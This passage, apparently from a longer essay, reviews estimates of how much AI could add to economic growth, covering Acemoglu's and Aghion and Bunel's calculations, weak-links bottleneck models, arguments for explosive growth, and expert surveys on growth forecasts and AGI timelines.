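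The takeover view is harder to test with any of these surveys. Technology companies lead by a wide margin, which fits both the takeover prediction that AI would advance fastest in software and the middle view, since programs are easy to check and software firms already have the necessary skills. The takeover view depends on AI contributing more to research inside a few AI companies, and that would barely show up in a survey of 1.2 million businesses.

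If AI caused the job losses among young workers, they fit well with the middle view, in which AI severely harms some occupations while total employment holds up. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI can do little useful work. Bender and Hanna would answer that employers may stop hiring because they believe the marketing. If so, firms that cut junior jobs should eventually find that the work isn't getting done and start hiring again. The gap grew between the 2025 and 2026 estimates, so there is no sign of that yet.

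## How much growth AI could add

The economic effects of AI measured so far are too small and too recent to show how much it will add to growth over a decade or more. Economists use models to estimate this, and the results range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to an economy growing 30% a year. Much of the difference comes from how the models treat work that AI cannot yet do.

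### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who first circulated it in 2024. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a technology lowers costs in a small part of the economy, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the proportional cost saving. Cutting costs by 10% in tasks that make up 5% of GDP therefore raises TFP by 0.5%.

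*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) presents Acemoglu's estimate as the product of four numbers. He starts with a study of language models that found tasks worth 19.9% of GDP were exposed to AI, meaning it could greatly reduce the time they take. He then assumes that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of those tasks, the figure for computer vision in *Beyond AI Exposure*. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

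For the saving on each task, Acemoglu averages two experiments. One found a gain of 14% for customer-service staff and the other a gain of 40% for professionals doing writing tasks, so he uses 27%. This is a saving on labour only, and labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks. The full calculation is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

or a gain of 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's own headline figure is 0.66%, equivalent to a labour share of about 0.53. Higher productivity also attracts investment. If capital earns a third of income, GDP eventually rises by one and a half times as much as TFP, so it would end up about 1% higher.

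Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient with several illnesses. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to less than 0.53% over the decade.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. The last column of the table shows what happens to Acemoglu's 0.07 if only one of his inputs changes:

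| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Annual gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 0.21 points |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 0.15 points |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.07 points |

Exposure makes the largest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60% is the weakest of their inputs. It comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, whereas two studies of individual tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. A job may depend on abilities that AI has and still consist mostly of tasks that AI cannot do. Aghion and Bunel also acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP, but assume that the GDP share would be similar. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, the formula gives 0.23 percentage points a year.

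Aghion and Bunel's case for a higher share of profitable tasks is stronger. The 23% was calculated at the prices of the time, and using it for a decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, which is one estimate of the recent trend, automation would be profitable in about half of the cases after ten years. If they fall by 50% a year, it would be profitable in about 80%. For the labour saving, Aghion and Bunel use the higher gain that customer-service staff reached after some months, about 25%, and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left out that experiment because its task was too narrow.

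Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, as electricity spread through industry. American growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% when computers and the internet spread after 1995. If AI does as much as electricity did, it will add 1.3 points a year until adoption is complete; if it does as much as computers and the internet did, it will add 0.8. This comparison assumes that the new technology caused all of the acceleration, and the history of American factories in the 1920s gives good reason to doubt that.

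Other estimates mostly fall within the same range. OECD economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025) expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to American TFP growth. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London bases his estimate on investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year for American labour productivity and about 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery, which hosted a talk by him. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude usage records and the same framework as Acemoglu to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points. People tend to give Claude the tasks on which it saves them the most time, so these records probably overstate the time saved on an average task.

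All of these figures are compatible with a middle outcome. An extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year would make an economy 0.7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 1.8 points a year would make it about 19% larger.

### A method that holds AI nearly still

Acemoglu's method allows for wider use of AI but hardly any improvement in what AI can do. The 19.9% exposure figure dates from 2023, when language models mostly answered questions and drafted text, and the cost savings come from experiments with models from about that time. Agents can now complete research tasks that take hours, so 19.9% is probably too low. The 23% is also out of date, because AI prices have fallen by at least 89% a year on Chan and colleagues' figures, compared with 50% in the most optimistic scenario for computer vision.

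Later evidence on cost savings is mixed. An agent that takes over a whole task can save much more than 27% of the labour, but checking the result reduces the saving. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported a gain of 0.29% over three years. That is about 0.1 points a year, which is closer to Acemoglu's forecast than to most others. His result has therefore held up in these early years, even though his inputs are now outdated. Slow adoption may explain both, in which case the gain would come later.

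This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI could profitably help with every task in the economy and saved 40% of the labour, TFP would rise by 23% over ten years, or about 2% a year. If AI did all the work and cost nothing, the formula would give 57%, or less than 5% a year. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and becomes inaccurate long before that point. An economy that cut all its costs by 57% could produce 2.3 times as much with the same resources (1/0.43), whereas the formula gives 1.57 times.

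The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on discovery. Aghion and Bunel point out that automating the production of goods raises growth temporarily, while automating the production of ideas could raise it permanently. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore a reasonable forecast for AI that changes little in a decade. It is of almost no use for forecasting the effects of AI that learns to do most work, which would require a model of how tasks depend on one another.

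### Bottleneck tasks

The economist William Baumol described the basic problem in a 1967 paper on what he called unbalanced growth. Suppose that car workers become twice as productive and their wages double. Musicians in a string quartet become no more productive, because a piece for four players still takes four players. But concert halls must raise musicians' pay or lose them to other work, so the price of a concert ticket doubles relative to that of a car. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending and employment goes to the work that has not improved, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate of its slowest part.

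Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, producing anything takes many tasks, and automation moves tasks from people to machines one after another. However good machines become at other tasks, the ones that are essential but hard to improve still limit growth.

How much a shortage of one task limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. If σ is between zero and 1, extra output of one task helps, but less and less. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another.

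Suppose that half of all tasks are office tasks and half are physical ones, and that σ is 0.5. If people produce an amount a of office tasks and an amount b of physical tasks, total output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Both amounts are 1 at the start, so output is 1. If AI then does the office tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, the term 0.5/a shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = 2b. If the former office workers do no other work, b is still 1 and output doubles. If they all take up physical work and are as good at it as the existing workers, b rises to 2 and output quadruples, which is the most that any improvement in office AI can achieve.

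A general formula covers any automated share β. Unlimited automation multiplies output by (1/(1−β))^(σ/(1−σ)) if labour stays put, and by (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) if it moves. The limit rises steeply as β approaches one:

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, labour stays | σ = 0.5, labour moves | σ = 0.3, labour stays | σ = 0.3, labour moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
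| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Raising the share of tasks that AI automates from 90% to 99% adds far more growth than raising it from zero to 50%, because everyone who still works can concentrate on the few tasks left. If AI automates every task, there is no limit to the growth it could add.

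These are limits on the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how long automation takes. A fourfold gain spread over fifty years adds 2.8% a year, so an economy that would have grown at 2% grows at almost 5%. If the same gain is spread over ten years, it adds 15% a year during that decade and nothing to growth afterward.

Workers can benefit from bottlenecks. In the example, when office tasks cost nothing, all income goes to the physical tasks, so wages rise with output. This continues only while some tasks still need people. Once a machine can do the last of them, nobody has to pay a person more than the machine costs.

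### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti try to measure these effects for the United States. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level, and newer studies find 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because firms respond to higher wages partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

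Computing provides more direct evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks were easy to substitute, firms would have used so much more computing as it got cheaper that its share would have risen. This is good evidence about computers that people had to operate, but weaker evidence about computers that can operate themselves, since those would take over tasks that people used to do.

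The same formula gives some surprisingly small gains. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and even unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti assume earns half of all labour income, would raise GDP by just under 20%. This assumes cognitive workers do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it equally well, the gain would be nearly 50%.

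Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of later TFP growth would have been lost. Most of the benefit of automating a task comes slowly, because machines keep getting better at it for decades, while people improve little.

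The study's main weakness is its data on automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines performed in each period, and its estimates were 33% for 1950 and 81% for 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation was actually half as fast as these estimates imply, their minimum for the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In their January draft, two months earlier, they put that figure at 19% and warned that the numbers would change. For 75 years, the simulation shows no visible difference between a future where machines eventually do every task and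 one where people always keep 3% of them.

The other simulation assumes that machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry. In his May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts growth in this case at 13% a year by 2040. In the March paper, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. However, the simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, which the American economy has not sustained since, so its dates are too early even if the shape of the curve is right.

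Jones thinks AI will bring much more change between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In a working paper with the same title as the talk, Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. A hospital needs all its essential systems to work, so an attacker needs to break only one. An economy could therefore have a middle outcome in growth while facing much more sudden risks.

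### What the weak-links model leaves out

The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that this model contains little that is specific to AI. Each new idea in the model improves machines across all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. In the office example, all spending ends up on physical tasks, so whoever invented a good robot would earn a fortune. This is a sound argument about incentives, but high rewards don't guarantee that the research will succeed. Builders and hospitals have taken a large share of spending for decades, and their productivity has risen slowly.

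The essay also objects that Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as a single stock, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. It suggests adding "digital workers", which firms could accumulate as they do machines. The main drag on growth in the model is the slow growth of human labour, and digital workers would remove it only if they could do the tasks that remain, such as electricians' work.

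Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after hearing Jones speak, accepts most of the model but disputes the dates. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon rewire a renovated building, run a kindergarten or look after a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger expects machines to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, mainly because of general-purpose robots, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger thinks robot software now mostly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

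Recent gains in simulated robotics give this some support, but 2030 is very soon. Once a robot can rewire a house in a demonstration, manufacturers still have to make it cheap and safe and build tens of millions of them. The post argues more convincingly that growth could explode without robot kindergarten teachers if machines could do all the work of mining, manufacturing, construction and research, because those tasks produce more machines.

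### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the modern case for explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy that uses the 30% threshold. He argues that for thousands of years, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its extra income on more AI workers. Estimates of ancient output are mostly guesswork, so the historical pattern is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

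The argument's main premise is that labour is the one major input that people cannot produce at will. If machines could do every task, output would depend only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. Suppose, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, that $2.50 of capital produces $1 of output a year, that people invest a fifth of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines also become 4% more productive each year, output grows by about 7%.

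After 18 years, each machine produces twice as much, which leaves more to invest, and output grows by 15% a year. After another 18 years, it grows by 31% a year. If people invested two fifths of output instead of one fifth, annual growth would pass 30% after about 17 years. So complete automation leads to explosive growth even if the pace of invention doesn't change, though it may take decades.

Automated research makes the process faster. Suppose an economy run by machines takes ten years to double, and discoveries during each doubling make the machines 20% more productive. The next doubling takes 8.3 years, the one after that takes 6.9, and infinitely many doublings would take only 60 years in total. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something missing from the model must eventually stop the acceleration. The equations don't determine whether that happens when growth reaches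 5% a year or 50%.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds that the AI workforce could grow very quickly. If a $40,000 computer could do the work of an employee who earns $60,000 a year, it would pay for itself in eight months, and its owner could buy another. As the number of AI workers rose, the price of their work would fall, which would slow this growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and find most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace people in most work, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

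Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which Erdil and Besiroglu helped to build, combines these arguments in one simulation. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these increase the computing power available for AI, so AI can do more tasks. This raises output, which funds more investment. The model includes bottlenecks because its tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Its least certain part is the link between computing power and automation. Users must choose how much computation full automation would take, and no experiment has measured that. If the true amount is a thousand times larger than they assume, explosive growth could come many years later.

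### Physical inputs, regulation and demand

Machines need energy, metals and land as well as instructions. Proponents of explosive growth point out that sunlight reaching the ground carries thousands of times more energy than people use, so the ultimate limit is far away. Construction time is a more immediate problem. If power stations take five years to build, a country growing at 3% a year must plan for 16% more capacity than it has today, while one growing at 30% must plan for 3.7 times today's capacity. Unless AI dramatically shortened construction times, the whole economy would have to plan for such growth at once, including the mines and factories that supply the power stations. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to remain a weak link after 2030.

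AI can add to the supply of labour, but not to the supply of land or ores. It can only help people find substitutes for them or waste less. If these inputs are essential, they eventually become the bottleneck in a fully automated economy. Engineers have been good at getting around such shortages, but never in an economy that doubled every two or three years.

Governments could also require human involvement by law. If a rule requires a licensed person's signature, for example, signing becomes a bottleneck task. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the strength of regulation as one of the main open questions, and the precedents are mixed. Several rich countries stopped building nuclear power stations for decades even though the technology worked. But an economy that grew by 30% a year for ten years would be more than eleven times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 2% a year. Few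 governments could keep their own rules as strict while a rival grew that fast, especially if they feared its army.

Demand could limit growth, because people may not want so much more of what machines can make. Jones suggests that a richer society may choose to value experiences that involve people, such as music and sport. This would slow measured growth considerably, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 40% a year and human services do not grow. Total growth is 20% when people spend half their money on each, but falls to 4% when they spend 90% on services.

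Limited demand could hold growth down if ordinary households decide what the economy produces, but it would not restrain a government or a few companies that wanted to expand as fast as possible. Companies can always use more machines to build more machines, and governments can buy weapons or send equipment into space.

### The speed at which people become unnecessary

In most of these models, growth depends mostly on how quickly the share of essential tasks that need people falls towards zero. Jones and Tonetti put that share at 67% in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a decline of about 1.7% a year. At that pace, it would take another 77 years to reach 5%. If σ is 0.3, labour moves freely and machines can produce unlimited output, reaching 5% would multiply output by 6.7, or 2.5% growth a year over those 77 years. If AI and robots brought the share down to 5% in ten years, the same gain would mean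 growth of about 21% a year.

Growth would then slow down if people kept the last 5%, and go on accelerating if they did not. A middle outcome therefore requires people to keep doing some of the work essential to making machines, energy or discoveries for decades, because the technology, the law or the supply of robots is not ready. The experts surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) seem to expect this, since they put growth at only about 4% a year even if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. That forecast assumes many tasks rather than all, which matters because in a weak-links economy, AI that surpasses people at 90% of tasks would have very different effects from AI that surpasses them at every task.

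## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

The forecast of about 4% growth comes from a survey that took people eight hours on average. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They asked how capable AI would be by 2030 and, separately, how each level of capability would affect the American economy. The answers help show whether people who forecast a middle outcome think AI will be weak or think it will be strong but have slow effects.

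### Three levels of capability in 2030

Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios:

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
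| Rapid | AI cuts years of research to months or days | AI surpasses every freelance software engineer | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical problems might delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

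On average, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, either of which would take AI well beyond a limited tool. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Economists differed widely, with a quarter putting the slow scenario at 17% or less and another quarter putting it at 60% or more.

The sample is small and partly self-selected. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 of them met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers by experience and location made little difference to the results. But weighting can't correct for the possibility that people willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI have unusual opinions about it.

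### Growth, work and wealth

The groups gave almost identical growth forecasts for the late 2020s, but AI experts expected much more than economists in the long run if progress was rapid:

| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | 80% interval for the rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
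| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The figure of about 4% combines forecasts from economists and AI experts. Economists alone expect annual growth of 3.5% in the rapid case, with a wide interval that includes both 1% and 7%. At 7%, the economy would double every ten years. At 1%, it would grow more slowly than today even though AI had surpassed people at most tasks. Some economists thought this possible if huge numbers of people stopped working or society became unstable.

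The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth a year is higher than the two official forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s, which are 1.3% and 1.6%. It is close to the 2.4% a year at which the economy grew from 2021 to 2025. The economists expect 2.0% even if AI progress is slow, so faster AI progress accounts for about half a percentage point of their forecast.

The 2.5% also follows from their other answers. For the late 2020s, the median economist expects 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5%.

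When economists explained why capable AI would raise growth so little, they most often cited uneven and delayed adoption, which they compared to that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh such obstacles. A few of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if, for example, much new production took place in space.

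Economists expect larger changes in work. In early 2026, 62% of American adults were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. The median economist expects 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which would be the lowest since monthly records began in 1948. The forecast with slow progress is 59.2%, so rapid AI accounts for about four points, or 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs, although some of those people might retire early because they could afford to. The unemployment forecast rises only to 6% because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

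In the rapid scenario, economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, compared with 71% in 2023. The share was last that high in 1939. They expect the median household's income to reach $100,000, up from about $80,600 in 2023 after adjusting for inflation. That is a rise of 24%, while the economy would more than double in size. Population growth explains part of the difference, and the figures are medians of answers to separate questions. Even so, they suggest that a typical household would receive a small part of the gain.

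The public is much more likely than economists to support broad remedies. A federal job guarantee is supported by 57% of the public but only 14% of economists. Among all economists, 72% favour retraining workers displaced by automation. The two groups' growth forecasts are too similar to explain the difference in support for broad remedies.

### What the experts disagree about

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of AI's effect on annual growth. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated an extra 1.5 percentage points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this reading, forecasters would mostly agree about the effects of any given AI system, but they differ over how capable AI will become.

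Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance of the economists' forecasts. The method is like picking an economist at random, using her odds to decide whether rapid progress happens, and then drawing a growth rate from her forecast for that case. Repeating this many times produces a spread of results, with four sources:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
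|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about whether progress will be rapid | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about its progress accounts for 0.3%. Most of the rest comes from each economist's uncertainty about her own forecast. For the AI experts' growth forecasts, the figures are 14.3% and 0.5%. They disagree far more about how many people will be in the labour force in 2050, and differences over AI's effects account for 62% of the variance in those forecasts.

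The 0.3% is so small because economists' disagreement about the odds of rapid progress has little effect on their growth forecasts. They expect growth in 2030 to be about one percentage point higher if progress is rapid. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. This disagreement therefore changes expected growth by only about 0.1 points (1 × 0.10). The standard deviation of all the growth forecasts is 1.49 points, and squaring 0.1/1.49 gives a little under 0.5%, close to the published share.

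Disagreement about AI progress thus matters little mainly because these economists expect rapid progress to have little effect on growth. Suppose they all expected growth of 30% a year after rapid progress and 2% otherwise. The same differences over the odds of rapid progress would then change expected growth by 2.8 points. Cunningham would then be right, because 2.8 points is far more than their present disagreement about its effects on growth, which has a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

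Depending on the forecasts, the method can attribute more of the variance to disagreement about the odds of rapid progress or to disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Disagreement about the odds then contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about effects contributes 3%.

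The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of them will happen as disagreement about effects. This would affect less than 2 of the 16 percentage points, even with the economists' wide range of odds, because growth differs by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different sets of forecasts. People who publish models choose what kind of AI to assume. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that generative AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI arrives. These two forecasts differ mainly because they assume different kinds of AI, which Cunningham says is true of published forecasts in general. Economists asked about the same AI still disagree about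 its effects, so most of their dispute would remain even if a breakthrough convinced them all that progress would be rapid.

### Anchoring on past growth

The survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards past growth rates. Some answers count against a strong effect. Respondents also saw historical figures for labour force participation, yet economists forecast a fall to 55%. The AI experts took the same survey, and at least a quarter of them forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

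These answers show that the historical data didn't prevent unusual forecasts. But an economist who wrote 3.5% might have written 5% without seeing the data, and testing this would require hiding the data from a random half of the respondents. Anchoring on the data would also have made the growth forecasts for the three scenarios too similar, which would reduce the share of variance due to disagreement about AI progress. The pooled forecasts also cap growth at 10%, which understates the growth expected by respondents who predict an explosion. The variance results are therefore not independent evidence that the growth forecasts are sound.

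### How seriously did economists take the rapid scenario?

Growth of 3.5% seems very low for a world in which AI has outperformed people at most cognitive and physical tasks for twenty years. The weak-links formula gives a rough estimate of how much automation that growth implies. At about 3.4% a year, the economy would be 41% larger after 25 years than at the 2% expected with slow progress. If σ is 0.3, unlimited automation of only 21% of tasks would produce that gain, provided that displaced workers moved to other work. If none of them did, 55% of tasks would have to be automated.

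The lower figure is closer to what the economists expect, because they think most people will keep working. They seem to assume employers will leave most tasks to people long after machines could do them. The true share could be higher than 21%, since real machines don't produce unlimited output.

Their answers about AI use fit this assumption. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is 33%. Respondents may be wrong to expect such slow adoption, but it gives them a reason to forecast low growth, so their forecasts don't show that they ignored the rapid-progress scenario.

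There is better evidence that some respondents softened the scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from its wording most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They take this as reassurance that respondents shared a similar picture of AI, but slower robotics restores a bottleneck that the scenario was supposed to remove. The 3.5% forecast is therefore more useful for AI that excels at office work than for AI with capable robots.

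### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also puts questions every month to a standing group of specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In February 2026 it gave the panel a shorter version of the same survey. Karger and colleagues report that the panel's median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. The panel answered later than many of the main survey's respondents, but it is also made up of different people, so the higher figure may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

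The panel's economists gave the same overall growth forecast for 2030, 2.5%, which is consistent with their higher odds of rapid progress. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points raises the overall forecast by only 0.1 points.

Computer scientists on the panel thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, giving it a median probability of 15%. But they expected it to produce 5% growth in 2030, while the economists expected 3%. The two groups therefore disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress.

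In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity or the car. The economists' growth forecasts also suggest a comparison with electricity. Their forecast for the late 2040s is 1.5 points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which is close to the 1.3 points that Aghion and Bunel credit to electricity.

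The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates for AGI than many AI companies do. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the typical expert thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2050 or not at all.

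These dates depend on a strict definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. One profession in which AI lags could therefore delay AGI by years. The rapid scenario only requires AI to surpass people at most tasks, which helps to explain how panel members could give it a substantial chance by 2030 and still expect AGI decades later.

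### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The research project AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the dates 2047 and 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 2047 date is for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

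For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the gap between these dates is not a forecast of how long adoption will take. For example, a hospital's refusal to use a perfect robot surgeon wouldn't delay either date.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, or nearly so. The two dates should therefore be nearly the same, and most of the gap between them is probably a framing effect.

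The order of the questions may have contributed. Before answering the question about full automation, people gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine as a judge or a priest may give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general. Most respondents never had to reconcile the two answers, because different people were asked each question.

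The forecasts also changed quickly. Both dates were later in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060 for every task. It is hard to say which survey better represents what AI researchers believe, and both surveys predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

The gap is weak evidence even for the claim that researchers expect some jobs to resist automation for a long time. The economists' estimates of working hours are more informative about adoption. The median economist, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, expects generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024.

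## Whether AGI timelines have two peaks

A median date such as 2047 or 2050 doesn't show how a forecast spreads probability across years. Some well-known forecasters expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later, which sounds like a bimodal distribution, with two peaks and a dip between them. If the dip is real and AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, people may have decades to absorb weaker AI first, which would make a middle outcome much more likely.

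### The argument for this decade or much later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think it unreasonable to single out the 2020s as the decade when AGI would arrive. Nobody knew what AGI would take, so he thought forecasters should spread their probability over many decades. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he explains that he changed his mind because he now thinks people should be uncertain about how much "effective compute" AGI requires, rather than about the year. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

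Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and by more than ten orders of magnitude over the decade. Even at its best, Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, produced only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade.

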